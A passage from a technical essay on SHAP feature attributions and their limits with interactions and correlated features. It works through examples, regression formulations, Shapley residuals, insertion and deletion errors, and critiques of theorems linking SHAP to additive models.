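The decline fits the theory, but interactions can't explain all of SHAP's errors here. SHAP should recover a linear model perfectly, yet the correlation was well below 1 even on the linear task. On the product task, about half of the total attribution went to noise features. Equal division gives nothing to a feature that the model ignores, so either the trained networks used the noise or the estimates were poor. Katakam also uses a different convention for the correct answers, multiplying each feature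 by the gradient, which credits each factor of a product with the whole product instead of half.

XOR data is a cleaner test in principle because its two features play identical roles. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), however, SHAP methods consistently scored one feature higher than the other, and no method tested matched the correct importances on average. Dividing the interaction equally can't produce that imbalance in a true XOR, so it must come from the trained models, the data or the estimation.

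These benchmarks are weaker evidence than the worked examples because their results mix the effect of equal division with estimation error, flaws in the trained models and disagreement about the correct answer.

### Reporting standalone and interaction effects separately

Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, proposes not to divide interactions at all. The method reports two effects for each feature:

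standalone effect = v({i}) − v(∅) = fᵢ

in-context effect = v(all features) − v(all features except i) = Σ f_S over all sets S that contain i

A feature's standalone effect is what it adds when no other feature is known, and its in-context effect is what it adds when all the others are known. Only the in-context effect includes the feature's interactions with the others, so the difference between the two effects is the feature's total interaction. The SHAP value includes a share of each interaction. With two features, it is exactly halfway between the two effects.

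Oh then gives the feature one of six labels that describe how it acts. For feature 1 in the earlier examples, with a baseline of 0 and every input equal to 1, the results are:

| Function | SHAP value | Standalone effect | In-context effect | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | amplified |
| OR | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | redundant |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | standalone |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | −1 | reversed |
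| x₁·x₂ − x₁·x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | inactive |

The sixth label, "gated", is for a feature whose effect another feature blocks without replacing it. If x₁ and x₂ are fair coin flips, x₁ has a pure effect of 1/4, an interaction of −1/4 and a SHAP value of 1/8 both in an OR at (1, 1) and in an AND at (1, 0). But x₁ is redundant in the OR, where x₂ already guarantees an output of 1, and gated in the AND, where x₂ guarantees an output of 0. Oh's method separates the cases by checking what the remaining features do on their own: x₂ alone raises the average output by 1/4 in the OR and lowers it by 1/4 in the AND.

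Oh tested the labels on models trained on functions with known logic. The labels were correct in 86% to 88% of cases overall, but in only about three-quarters of the redundant and gated cases.

On four real datasets, Oh compared pairs of SHAP values that had the same sign and differed by at most 10%. Depending on the dataset, 45% to 57% of these pairs had different labels. In two wine samples, for instance, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175, but it acted alone in one and was amplified by other features in the other. The comparison covers only the 812 of 3,360 scores with labels that were confident and not "inactive", so the percentages don't describe SHAP values in general.

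The extra detail can matter to readers of an explanation. In a model of medical insurance charges, Oh found that smoking had a large standalone effect. Other features added an average of about $7,200 to that effect for smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more, and subtracted about $8,800 for other smokers.

SHAP still ranked features well. When Oh replaced the top-ranked features in the wine data, the predicted probability fell by an average of 0.155 with SHAP's ranking, 0.146 with the new method's and 0.097 with a random one. The new method is also slower than a standard SHAP estimator, and its labels depend on a threshold for the smallest effect that counts. Oh did not test whether the labels help people.

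Two effects per feature are still a summary and can miss how a feature matters, as the last row of the table shows. In x₁·x₂ − x₁·x₃, feature 1 adds nothing alone or when both other features are known, so its label is "inactive", even though it matters when only one of the others is known.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, propose a measure that covers such cases. They record how much a feature reduces the model's error when it joins each possible coalition, then report three numbers:

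- **Unique:** the smallest reduction in any coalition.
- **Redundant:** the reduction when the feature is alone, minus the smallest.
- **Synergistic:** the largest reduction, minus the reduction when the feature is alone.

If we measure squared error from the full model's output, feature 1 in x₁·x₂ − x₁·x₃ gets unique, redundant and synergistic scores of −1, 1 and 0, so it no longer looks inactive. In the same order, each feature gets 0, 0 and 1 in the AND, and 0, 1 and 0 in the OR. In the plain average, each feature gets 1/4, 1/2 and 0. The features appear partly redundant even though they don't interact, because squaring makes the first reduction in error larger than the second. The exact calculation needs all 2^d coalitions, so Aghilar and colleagues use sampling when there are many features.

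## How well can one score per feature predict the effect of removing features?

In the running example at (1, 1), the SHAP values are 1.5 and 0.5. Removing the first feature lowers the output by 2, so using its SHAP value to predict the effect gives an error of 0.5. We can measure such errors for every coalition at once because SHAP values also solve a regression problem.

### SHAP as a regression

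Treat each coalition as a data point. The quantity to predict is v(S), and the prediction is a constant plus the scores of the features in S. The regression chooses the scores that minimize

Σ w(S) · [ v(S) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢ ]²

The outer sum runs over every coalition except the empty one and the full one, and the inner sum over the features in S. Those two coalitions must fit exactly:

φ₀ = v(∅) and φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_d = v(all features)

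The second condition is local accuracy, which we can call the sum constraint. The weights are

w(S) = (d − 1) / [ (d choose |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

With these weights, the best scores are exactly the Shapley values. In the running example, only the coalitions {1} and {2} remain, and they have equal weight. The scores must sum to 2 and be as close as possible to 1 and 0, so they are 1.5 and 0.5, each 0.5 too high.

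In *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016), Faigle and Grabisch credit the result to 1988 work by Abraham Charnes and colleagues. Lundberg and Lee found it independently and noticed the earlier version in econometrics while preparing their paper. Their proof was incomplete, and van Batenburg gives a full one.

The weights favour very small and very large coalitions. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine counts 70 times as much as a coalition of five. Any positive weights that depend only on a coalition's size give scores that satisfy efficiency, symmetry and linearity. The Shapley weights also ensure that the scores satisfy the dummy axiom, which requires a score of 0 for any feature the model ignores. For example, suppose a model computes the AND of three features and ignores a fourth, with every input 1 and every baseline 0. Equal weights would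 give the ignored feature a score of 1/16 and the others 5/16 each, while the Shapley weights give 0 and 1/3.

So SHAP is the best additive fit only for one choice of weights and constraints. Faigle and Grabisch prove that every linear rule for scoring players solves some least-squares problem, so being a best fit doesn't distinguish SHAP from other linear rules. For example, with equal weights, a free constant and no sum constraint, the best fit is the Banzhaf value, another score from game theory. It averages what a feature adds to each coalition of the other features, counting all coalitions equally.

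### What the fit leaves over

The equal-division formula gives the error for each coalition. For a coalition T, the scores overshoot the true value by

Σ f_S · |S ∩ T| / |S| over all sets S that are not inside T

Here |S ∩ T| is the number of members of S that are in T. An interaction should count only when all its members are present, but SHAP counts a share of it for each member present. These errors are zero for every coalition only if v has no interactions.

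A common summary of the errors is R², which is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the model's output across coalitions. A perfect explanation has an R² of 1, and one that always predicts the average output has an R² of 0. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) measures faithfulness for language models with R², testing each explanation on 10,000 random patterns of hidden words or sentences.

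For the AND at an input of all ones, with a baseline of zeros, SHAP's R² is 1/3 with two features and about −280 with ten. A negative value means that the scores predict worse than a constant would. With ten features, the true output is 0 for every coalition except the full one, while SHAP's prediction rises by 0.1 with each feature. The best unconstrained additive fit has an R² of about 0.01, the same 1% that a GAM-1 keeps when the features are fair coin flips. Additivity alone therefore makes a good fit impossible, and the further drop to −280 comes from requiring the prediction to start at 0 and the scores to sum to 1. SHAP's coalition weights make no difference here, because the features are interchangeable and any weights based on coalition size would give each feature a score of 1/10.

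More computation doesn't reduce the errors that exact scores make when predicting the effect of removing features. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) used KernelSHAP to estimate the scores for one census-income prediction 250 times. Nearly all of the error in those estimates was random variation between runs, which larger samples reduce.

A poor match between SHAP scores and the measured effects of removing features also doesn't prove that the features interact. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for a language model's internal features with the change in the model's output when those features were removed or adjusted. Most of the associations were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the scores came from probes, which are small models trained on the internal features,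 and some were linear. A linear probe has no interactions for SHAP to miss, so at least part of the mismatch must have another cause, such as differences between the probe and the language model.

### Shapley residuals

R² gives one number for a whole explanation. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, ask instead which scores a reader should distrust. They calculate a residual for each feature as follows:

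1. Picture the coalitions as the corners of a cube with d dimensions, where each edge joins two coalitions that differ by one feature.
2. Label each edge with the change in v when that feature arrives.
3. For feature i, keep the labels on the edges where i arrives and set all the others to zero.
4. Find the value function vᵢ whose changes along the edges come closest to these labels in total squared error.
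5. Subtract those changes from the labels. The differences that remain are the Shapley residual of feature i.

The method relies on a theorem by Ari Stern and Alexander Tettenhorst that the SHAP value of feature i equals the total rise in vᵢ from the empty coalition to the full one. A value function vᵢ can match every label, leaving a residual of zero, if and only if feature i adds the same amount to every coalition.

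The running example at (1, 1) shows why. These are the results for feature 1:

| Edge | Label | Closest fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ to {1} | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| {1} to {1, 2} | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| ∅ to {2} | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| {2} to {1, 2} | 2 | 1.75 | 0.25 |

The first two edges form one route from the empty coalition to the full one, and the last two form another. The labels sum to 1 along the first route and 2 along the second. A value function must rise by the same amount along both, so none can match all the labels. The closest fit rises by 1.5, which is the SHAP value of x₁, and leaves a residual. The residual distinguishes this function from the additive function 1.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂, which has the same SHAP values at this input but no residual.

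Kumar and colleagues also define residuals for sets of features, which can show which features interact. They compare the models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), using independent features with mean zero. All three SHAP values are 1 in both models. In the first model, every residual is zero. In the second, x₂ and x₃ each have a non-zero residual, but the residual for the pair {x₂, x₃} is zero, so the two features interact with each other and not with x₁.

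Their main experiment used a dataset of 20,560 sensor readings to predict whether an office was occupied. They trained a small decision tree on two features, the light level and the hour, and it separated occupied from empty rooms almost perfectly (an area under the ROC curve of 0.991, where 1 is perfect). They then computed exact SHAP values and residuals for 1,000 test readings. One cluster of readings had light scores near zero but large residuals. For a light level of 320 at hour 10, the values were:

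| Known features | Predicted probability of occupancy | SHAP's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| hour | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| light | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| both | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Learning the light level raises the prediction by 0.16 if the hour is unknown and lowers it by 0.24 if the hour is known. The SHAP value for light is the average of the two changes, −0.04. A reader would probably conclude that light hardly mattered, even though it had a sizeable effect in both cases. The last column, computed from the SHAP values, is off by 0.20 whenever only one feature is known.

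A large residual shows that a feature's effect depends on the other features, but not how. The residual has one entry for every edge of the cube, so Kumar and colleagues report only its overall size, scaled by the size of the edge labels. Under the conditional rule, correlation between features can produce a residual even when the model is linear. Calculating the residual exactly requires v for every coalition, which limits the calculation to about 20 to 30 features. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether reporting the residual helps people make better decisions.

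### Insertion and deletion errors

SHAP is only one way to choose the scores. A stronger claim would be that no set of single-feature scores can predict removals well. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, argue for a claim of this kind to motivate a neural network that scores groups of features. They remove a feature by setting it to zero and define two errors for each subset S:

insertion error = | f(only S present) − f(nothing present) − Σ αᵢ |

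deletion error = | f(everything present) − f(everything except S) − Σ αᵢ |

Each αᵢ is the score of feature i, and the sums run over the features in S. The first error is for adding S to an empty input, and the second is for removing S from a complete one. The total error is the sum of the errors over all 2^d subsets. The scores can be any numbers and need not sum to the prediction, so a lower bound on the total error applies to SHAP and every other method that gives one score per feature.

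You and colleagues study two functions of binary features at the input where every feature is 1. The monomial is the product of all d features, which is their AND. The binomial splits the features into three equal blocks and adds two ANDs, one over the first and middle blocks and the other over the middle and last blocks. The features are linked only because the function multiplies them. The paper describes such features as highly correlated, but its theorems don't use a data distribution.

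Finding the scores with the smallest total error is a linear program, which minimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. Every linear program has a companion problem called the dual, and any permitted solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the original minimum. The two main theorems state this bound for the deletion error of the monomial and the insertion error of the binomial. They don't give its size, and one permitted solution gives a bound of zero, so the theorems by themselves don't show that the error is positive or that it grows.

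The evidence for growth comes from a solver. You and colleagues computed the bounds for 2 to 20 features and fitted exponential curves to the results:

| Function | Error | Fitted minimum total |
|---|---|---|
| Monomial | deletion | −1.030 + e^(−1.171 + 0.665d) |
| Binomial | insertion | 4.778 + e^(1.332 + 0.198d) |

They label the continued growth as a conjecture in both cases. The second curve probably has a sign error in its constant. For three features, it gives a minimum total error of about 12, but scoring every feature zero gives a total error of only 4. Subtracting the constant gives the true minimum, about 2.

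For the monomial, we can settle the question by hand. Swapping features doesn't change the total error, and averaging several sets of scores can't make it worse than their average error, so some set of equal scores must be among the best. If each score is a, the total deletion error is

Σ (d choose k) · |1 − k·a| for k from 1 to d

The minimum total does grow exponentially. When d is even, it equals (d choose d/2) − 1, reached at a = 2/d. That is 251 for ten features and 184,755 for twenty, close to the fitted curve.

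### What "grows exponentially" means here

The total is the sum of 2^d errors, one for each subset of features, so it would double with each new feature if the average error stayed the same. Both fitted curves grow more slowly, with each new feature multiplying the exponential term by about 1.94 for the monomial and 1.22 for the binomial, so the average error per subset falls as features are added.

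The average error per subset falls slowly for the monomial as the number of features grows. Dividing (d choose d/2) by 2^d gives roughly the square root of 2/(πd), which is 0.25 for ten features and 0.08 for a hundred. The average falls much faster for the binomial if every feature gets a score of zero. The total insertion error is then 2·2^(d/3), because few subsets contain all the features of either AND. With 18 features, the total is 128 across 262,144 subsets, or about 0.0005 per subset. SHAP's average error on the same test is almost 1, and the function's largest value is 2.

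Zeros do well because the test counts every subset equally, and nearly all subsets leave the output at 0. You and colleagues prove that zeros have a total insertion error of at most 1 for the monomial. But zeros aren't the better explanation, because they don't explain why the output is 1 when all the features are present, which is the prediction the user wanted to understand.

### Additivity or the sum constraint?

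The AND of ten features shows how much of SHAP's error comes from each source. The table gives total errors over 1,024 subsets when every feature has the same score:

| Score per feature | Sum of scores | Insertion error | Deletion error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1,023 |
| 1/10 (SHAP) | 1 | 511 | 511 |
| 1/5 | 2 | 1,023 | 251 |

SHAP's total deletion error and total insertion error are equal because its scores sum to the full change in output, which makes the error from deleting a subset S the same as the error from inserting all the other features. For d features, each total is 2^(d−1) − 1, or about 1/2 per subset. No other scores with the same sum can give a lower total on this function.

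On insertion alone, nearly all of SHAP's error comes from requiring the scores to sum to the model's output, since dropping that constraint cuts the total error from 511 to 1. On deletion alone, dropping it cuts the total only to 251, and the remaining error, about half, is due to additivity. However, the scores that achieve these reductions are not locally accurate, because they sum to 0 for insertion and 2 for deletion, while the model's output is 1.

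The local accuracy constraint stops mattering if the same scores have to predict both insertions and deletions. Take any subset S of the features other than the empty set and the full set. Inserting S into an empty input changes the AND's output by 0, while deleting S from the full input changes it by 1. A single-feature explanation predicts both changes with the same number, the sum of the scores in S, so its two errors must add up to at least 1. For d features there are 2^d − 2 such subsets, so with ten features the combined error is at least 1,022. SHAP's combined error is exactly 1,022, so all of it is due to additivity and none to local accuracy.

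This argument doesn't apply to scores for groups of features, which can count differently towards insertions and deletions. As defined by You and colleagues, a group's score counts towards an insertion only if the whole group is inserted, but towards a deletion if any member is deleted. One group containing every feature, with a score of 1, therefore predicts every insertion and deletion of the AND without error. The binomial needs two groups. More generally, You and colleagues prove that a polynomial whose terms involve m different sets of features needs at most m groups for zero error. The explanation is short only when m is small, and a function of d yes/no features can have as many as 2^d − 1 such sets.

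## What do the theorems linking SHAP to additive models prove?

The SHAP scores at a single input are not always enough to tell an additive function from one with interactions. Scores at many inputs contain more information because the reader can compare them. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that such scores trace every curve of a GAM-1. Enouen and Liu claim that once the models under consideration include interactions, the scores are not enough to answer some questions about them. Bordt and von Luxburg's theorem holds as stated, but Enouen and Liu's holds only for a reader who ignores some of the scores.

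### Recovering the curves of an additive model

Consider any GAM-1, g(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d). Under the interventional rule, each missing feature contributes its average, so the value of a coalition S is

v(S) = c + Σ gⱼ(xⱼ) over the features in S + Σ E[gⱼ(Xⱼ)] over the others

When feature i joins, gᵢ(xᵢ) replaces E[gᵢ(Xᵢ)] and nothing else changes. The change is the same for every coalition, so it is also the average over all orderings:

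φᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ) − E[gᵢ(Xᵢ)]

This is the GAM-1 case of Bordt and von Luxburg's recovery theorem. It holds under the interventional rule even if the features are correlated, and under the conditional rule if they are independent. The full theorem also covers GAM-k models, for explanations that score groups of up to k features. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) derives the same formula for independent features and uses it to show that SHAP can be computed efficiently for a GAM-1, with one average per feature instead of a sum over 2^d coalitions.

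Recovery also works in practice, at least in a simple case. Bordt and von Luxburg trained a GAM-1 on census data to predict whether a Californian's commute takes more than 20 minutes. When they ran KernelSHAP with default settings, the scores for a workplace-location code fell almost exactly on the model's own curve for that feature.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, point out that the converse is also true. If each score depends only on its own feature, the model must be additive, because local accuracy then makes it a constant plus a sum of one-feature functions. So under the interventional rule, plotting each feature's scores against its values gives a single curve for every feature if and only if the model is a GAM-1.

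### Which questions can SHAP settle?

Enouen and Liu's Theorem 1 is about classes of models. A hypothesis divides a class into two groups, and the reader must use the explanation to decide which group contains the model. The theorem states that SHAP succeeds on every hypothesis about a class if and only if no model in the class has interactions. (Enouen and Liu use the conditional rule, under which being free of interactions is a stricter condition than being a GAM-1 if features are correlated. With independent features, the two conditions are the same.)

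To succeed on every hypothesis, the reader must be able to identify the exact model from its explanation. If two models in the class have the same explanation, a hypothesis can put them in different groups, and the reader can't tell which group is correct. The reader can't recover a model's constant from SHAP scores alone, so we'll assume that they also know the average prediction.

The result depends on what counts as the explanation. Enouen and Liu choose an input x* and define the SHAP trace as all d scores at x* and at every input that differs from x* in one feature. They then extend the trace to a function of all inputs, which they call its completion:

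C(x) = Σ φᵢ(x*₁, …, xᵢ, …, x*_d)

Each term is the score of feature i at the input that matches x* except in feature i, which takes its value from x. The completion is the model a reader would infer by assuming that the features act separately.

In the running example, x₁ + x₁·x₂, the scores are φ₁ = x₁ + x₁·x₂/2 and φ₂ = x₁·x₂/2. With x* = (1, 1), the completion is

C(x) = φ₁(x₁, 1) + φ₂(1, x₂) = 1.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂

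This is the additive function h that has the same scores as the running example at (1, 1). Their full traces are:

| Input | Scores for x₁ + x₁·x₂ | Scores for h |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| (−1, 1) | −1.5 and −0.5 | −1.5 and 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | 0.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |

The completion uses both scores in the first row, the score of x₁ in the second and the score of x₂ in the third. The two functions differ only in the scores that the completion does not use.

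### The proof in both directions

Enouen and Liu prove a more detailed version of the claim in Theorem 5, in an appendix. One direction follows from recovery. If no model in the class has interactions, each score is the feature's own curve, so the completion equals the model apart from the constant.

The same argument works if all the models share a known interaction. For example, suppose every model in a class is x₁·x₂ plus some GAM-1. SHAP is linear, so the reader can subtract the known scores of x₁·x₂ and recover the rest. Theorem 5 allows this case, which Enouen and Liu call a shift, but Theorem 1 as worded excludes it.

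For the other direction, suppose that the class contains a model F with an interaction. The proof assumes that the class also contains every additive function, and asserts that some two members must then have the same trace. It doesn't construct the pair, but with independent features we can do so using the completion:

1. Let G be the completion of F at x*. It is additive, so it belongs to the class and differs from F.
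2. Every pure effect averages to zero over any one of its features, so φᵢ averages to zero as feature i varies. Each term of G is therefore already centred.
3. By recovery, the score of feature i in G is exactly that term, which matches F's score for feature i when only that feature moves away from x*.

F and G therefore have the same completion, and a reader who relies on it can't tell them apart. This holds for every x* and every kind of interaction.

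### Where the negative half needs repair

The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that the class contains the additive functions. The theorem does not state this assumption and is false without it. For example, the class containing only the functions 0 and x₁·x₂ includes an interaction, but the SHAP values at (1, 1) are 0 and 0 for the first function and 1/2 and 1/2 for the second, so a single explanation is enough to tell them apart.

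The wording of Theorem 5 is also wrong. It states that SHAP succeeds when the class, after a shift, is "not a superset" of the additive functions. Read literally, this means SHAP fails on the class of all additive functions, since every set is a superset of itself. The proof shows the opposite and uses "subset", which is presumably what the theorem should say.

A more important problem is that Theorem 5 refers to the SHAP trace, which includes all d scores at each input, whereas F and G only have to match on the scores used in the completion. For x₁·x₂, the score of x₂ is x₁·x₂/2, so changing x₁ from 1 to −1 at (1, 1) changes that score from 1/2 to −1/2. In an additive function with independent inputs, changing only x₁ never changes the score of x₂. The full trace at (1, 1) therefore distinguishes x₁·x₂ from every additive function. The class containing x₁·x₂ and all the additive functions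 meets every condition in the proof, yet the full trace identifies each of its members.

If the features are fair coin flips with values +1 or −1, any GAM-2 can be identified from the full trace. A GAM-2 has no interactions of more than two features, so flipping xⱼ changes the score of xᵢ by exactly the pure effect of the pair. In the running example, flipping x₁ lowers the score of x₂ from 0.5 to −0.5, a drop of 1, which equals the pure effect of the pair at (1, 1).

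The full trace still has limits. With ten coin flips, it contains 110 scores, from 11 inputs with ten scores each, while a function can have 1,023 separate pure effects. It can also miss a two-feature interaction if the features take more than two values. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance one, and consider

(x₁² − 1)·(x₂² − 1)

Each factor averages to zero, so the function is purely an interaction between the two features, and each feature's score is half the output. The output is 0 whenever either feature equals 1. Changing only one feature from (1, 1) leaves the other at 1, so every score in the trace is 0. A function that always outputs 0 would have the same trace, but this one outputs 1 at (0, 0) and 9 at (2, 2).

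With independent features, the negative result therefore holds for the completion in any class that contains all the additive functions and at least one interaction. For the full trace, it holds in only some of these classes.

The distinction between the full trace and the completion also matters for the questions studied by Bilodeau and colleagues, such as whether raising one feature would raise the prediction. Enouen and Liu argue that these questions are easy to answer from the trace, because each varies only one feature. That is true of the full trace, where the scores at each input sum to the model's output minus its average, but not of the completion. In the running example, changing x₂ from 1 to −1 at (1, 1) lowers the completion by 1 but the output by 2. So the argument that one-feature questions can be answered from SHAP scores relies on all the scores, even though the proof that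 SHAP can't handle interactions requires the reader to ignore some of them.

### The reply from local accuracy

A defender of SHAP can reject the limit altogether. The scores at every input sum to the model's output minus a constant and, as Günther and colleagues note, each score generally depends on all the features. The scores at all inputs therefore determine any model up to that constant. In the extreme case of the parity of ten coin flips, the best GAM-1 is a constant, but each SHAP value is a tenth of the parity, so the ten scores add up to the right output. In this sense, SHAP isn't limited to the functions a GAM-1 can represent.

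This reply is correct, but the reader recovers the model by adding up the scores, which just gives back the predictions that SHAP was supposed to explain. A method that ignored the features and gave each one an equal share of f(x) − φ₀ would determine the model just as well. For parity, SHAP gives exactly those equal shares. The reader would also need an explanation for every input, or 1,024 of them for ten coin flips, and each feature's score would depend on all ten features, making it no easier to inspect than the model.

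The individual scores can nevertheless contain information that the predictions at the same inputs don't. In the running example, the outputs at (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1) are 2, −2 and 0. The additive function 2·x₁ + x₂ − 1 has the same three outputs, so they can't show that the model has an interaction. The SHAP scores at those inputs can, because the score of x₂ changes when only x₁ changes. This extra information comes from running the model on other inputs to calculate the scores.

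### Scatter as evidence of interactions

People look for this kind of movement in a SHAP dependence plot, which has one dot per input, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced these plots as an alternative to partial dependence plots, which show a feature's average effect as a line. According to the documentation for SHAP's scatter plot, vertical spread among dots with the same feature value is a sign of interactions.

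With independent features, we can calculate how much scatter to expect. Define a feature's scatter as the variance that remains in its score once its own value is fixed, averaged over those values. Each interaction S contributes V_S / |S|² to the scatter of each of its members, because each member's score includes f_S / |S|. Adding this up over all features gives

total scatter = Σ V_S / |S| over sets S of two or more features

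The squared error of the best GAM-1 is the sum of the same V_S without the division. An interaction has between 2 and d members, so this error is between 2 and d times the total scatter. In the running example, each score has a scatter of 1/4, for a total of 1/2, and the best GAM-1 has a squared error of 1.

Günther and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't require independence and can apply to just one region of the data. If no feature's scatter in the region exceeds ε, some additive function approximates the model there with a mean squared error of at most d²·ε. For the running example, the bound is 4 × 1/4 = 1, which equals the error of the best GAM-1. Conversely, they prove that under the interventional rule, if a model is within ε of a GAM-1 at every input, including the artificial ones created by removing features, no feature's scatter exceeds 4ε².

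These results are a good defence of SHAP against the charge that it hides interactions. A set of dependence plots can show that the model isn't additive, which a GAM-1 fitted to the same model can't do by itself. But the plots alone don't establish which features interact. In a model of mortality, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) traces most of the scatter in the plot for blood pressure to an interaction with age. Colouring the dots by age suggested this, but confirming it required separate scores for pairs of features. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) cautions that even coloured plots are hard to read when interactions are complex.

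Higher-order interactions also produce less scatter for the same loss of accuracy. A two-feature parity and a ten-feature parity both have a variance of 1, and a GAM-1 misses all of it. The total scatter is 1/2 with two features and 1/10 with ten.

A plot without scatter can also mislead if it covers only part of the data. For the function 3·x₂ − 4·x₁·x₂, with fair coin flips as before, the score of x₂ equals x₂ whenever x₁ is 1. A plot of the scores of x₂ for only those inputs therefore shows a clean line rising from −1 to 1, but the output is −x₂, which falls from 1 to −1. The two differ because the score of x₁ falls from 2 to −2 as x₂ rises, although x₁ is constant. This is why Günther and colleagues' bound requires low scatter in the scores of every feature, not just the one of interest.

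They found the same problem in a model of heart disease. Across one patient and the 50 most similar patients, the SHAP values for age rose with age, but that one patient's predicted risk fell when they increased only age. Their remedy is an "explanation card", which adds a band to the dependence plot to show how much the prediction can change when age varies for any patient in the group. For another patient, the same model produced a narrow band, so the plot was a reasonable guide to the effect of age. The band comes from running the model at different ages, so it adds information that the SHAP plot lacks.

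### Readings that remain capped

Most readers use SHAP in simpler ways than combining all the scores at all inputs, and local accuracy doesn't remove the limits on those uses.

People usually read SHAP scores at a single input, where many different functions can have the same scores. These scores reveal even less about the model than a full GAM-1 would, because they give only one point on each of its curves. Enouen and Liu give the example of cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂), an additive function where both features are uniform between −1 and 1. At x₁ = 1/4 the first feature has a SHAP value of 0, although changing it can move the output up or down by 1. Enouen and Liu recommend checking whether a feature's score is zero at every input before concluding that the feature doesn't matter.

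Another way to read SHAP scores is to add up those in a coalition to predict the model's output for that coalition. These predictions are right for every coalition only if every interaction is zero at the input being explained. The limit therefore depends on the input as well as the model. The function (x₁² − 1)·(x₂² − 1) has an interaction, but at (1, 1) every coalition has value 0 and SHAP predicts them all correctly. At (2, 2), SHAP predicts 4.5 when only one feature is present, but the true value is 0.

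The link with GAMs is closest when a reader draws one curve through each dependence plot. With independent features, the average score at a given value of feature i is the pure effect fᵢ, because the interactions average to zero. Adding these average curves to φ₀ gives the best GAM-1, so the reader misses all the variance due to interactions. Enouen and Liu are right that SHAP, read this way, has the same weakness as a GAM. The completion of a trace is also additive but can be further from the model, because it is based on a single input. In the running example, the completion at (1, 1) has a mean squared error of 1.5, compared with 1 for the average curves.

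*Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) compares curves built from SHAP values with additive models trained by distillation. It recommends SHAP for explaining individual predictions and distillation for describing a model as a whole. If the features are independent and the SHAP values are exact, no distilled GAM-1 can have a lower mean squared error than the average SHAP curves. Any advantage of distillation on that measure must therefore come from correlated features or from errors in estimating the SHAP curves.

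## What changes when the features are correlated?

Interventional SHAP recovers the curves of any GAM-1 even when the features are correlated, but conditional SHAP generally doesn't. Conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature the model ignores and attribute an interaction to a model with only one term.

### A model that ignores one feature

Suppose the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. The model ignores x₂, but x₂ still helps predict the output, because the average of x₁ given x₂ is ρx₂.

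| Known features | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ | 0 | ρ·x₂ |
| both | x₁ | x₁ |

Interventional SHAP gives the scores x₁ and 0. Conditional SHAP gives

φ₁ = ½·[x₁ − 0] + ½·[x₁ − ρ·x₂] = x₁ − ρ·x₂/2

φ₂ = ½·[ρ·x₂ − 0] + ½·[x₁ − x₁] = ρ·x₂/2

At (1, 1) with ρ = 0.8, the scores are 0.6 and 0.4, so the unused feature gets 40% of the credit.

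The conditional pure effects are x₁ for the first feature, ρ·x₂ for the second and −ρ·x₂ for the pair. The pair's effect counts as an interaction, even though the model doesn't combine the two features. The term only cancels the information in x₂ that x₁ already provides.

Bordt and von Luxburg use the model x₁ + x₂ to show that their recovery theorem needs independent features under the conditional rule. Under that rule, the first feature's score is (1 + ρ/2)·x₁ − (ρ/2)·x₂, which depends on both features. A dependence plot of these scores would have vertical scatter even though the model is additive, so scatter is evidence of interactions only under the interventional rule. The same is true of Shapley residuals, as *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes.

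### Additive models with conditional interactions

Enouen and Liu call a function ANOVA-1 if its conditional decomposition contains only a constant and one-feature terms. In Theorem 3, they state that these functions are a strict subset of the GAM-1 functions when the features are correlated.

A GAM-1 belongs to ANOVA-1 only if each of its curves has the same average whatever the values of the other features. Correlation makes this hard to satisfy. With two correlated normal features, the average of any non-constant curve in one depends on the value of the other, so the only ANOVA-1 functions are constants, and even f = x₁ is excluded.

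The interventional decomposition doesn't have this problem. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) describes it as "minimal", which means it includes an effect for a group of features only if the model can't be written without a term containing that whole group.

Enouen and Liu's Theorem 1 concerns ANOVA-1, so for correlated features it seems to rule out SHAP for almost every additive model. That is too pessimistic. Consider all the linear models β₁·x₁ + β₂·x₂ with the same two normal features. Under the conditional rule, the scores have these slopes:

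- φ₁ rises by β₁ + ρ·β₂/2 for each unit of x₁.
- φ₂ rises by β₂ + ρ·β₁/2 for each unit of x₂.

A reader who knows ρ can solve these two equations for β₁ and β₂, so the scores identify the model exactly. The theorem's proof requires two different models with the same scores, and no such pair exists in this class.

However, a reader who doesn't make this correction will misjudge the effect of x₂. For f = x₁ with ρ = 0.8, the slopes are 1 and 0.4, so the reader could conclude that raising x₂ by 1 would raise the output by 0.4, when it would have no effect.

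### Synergy and redundancy

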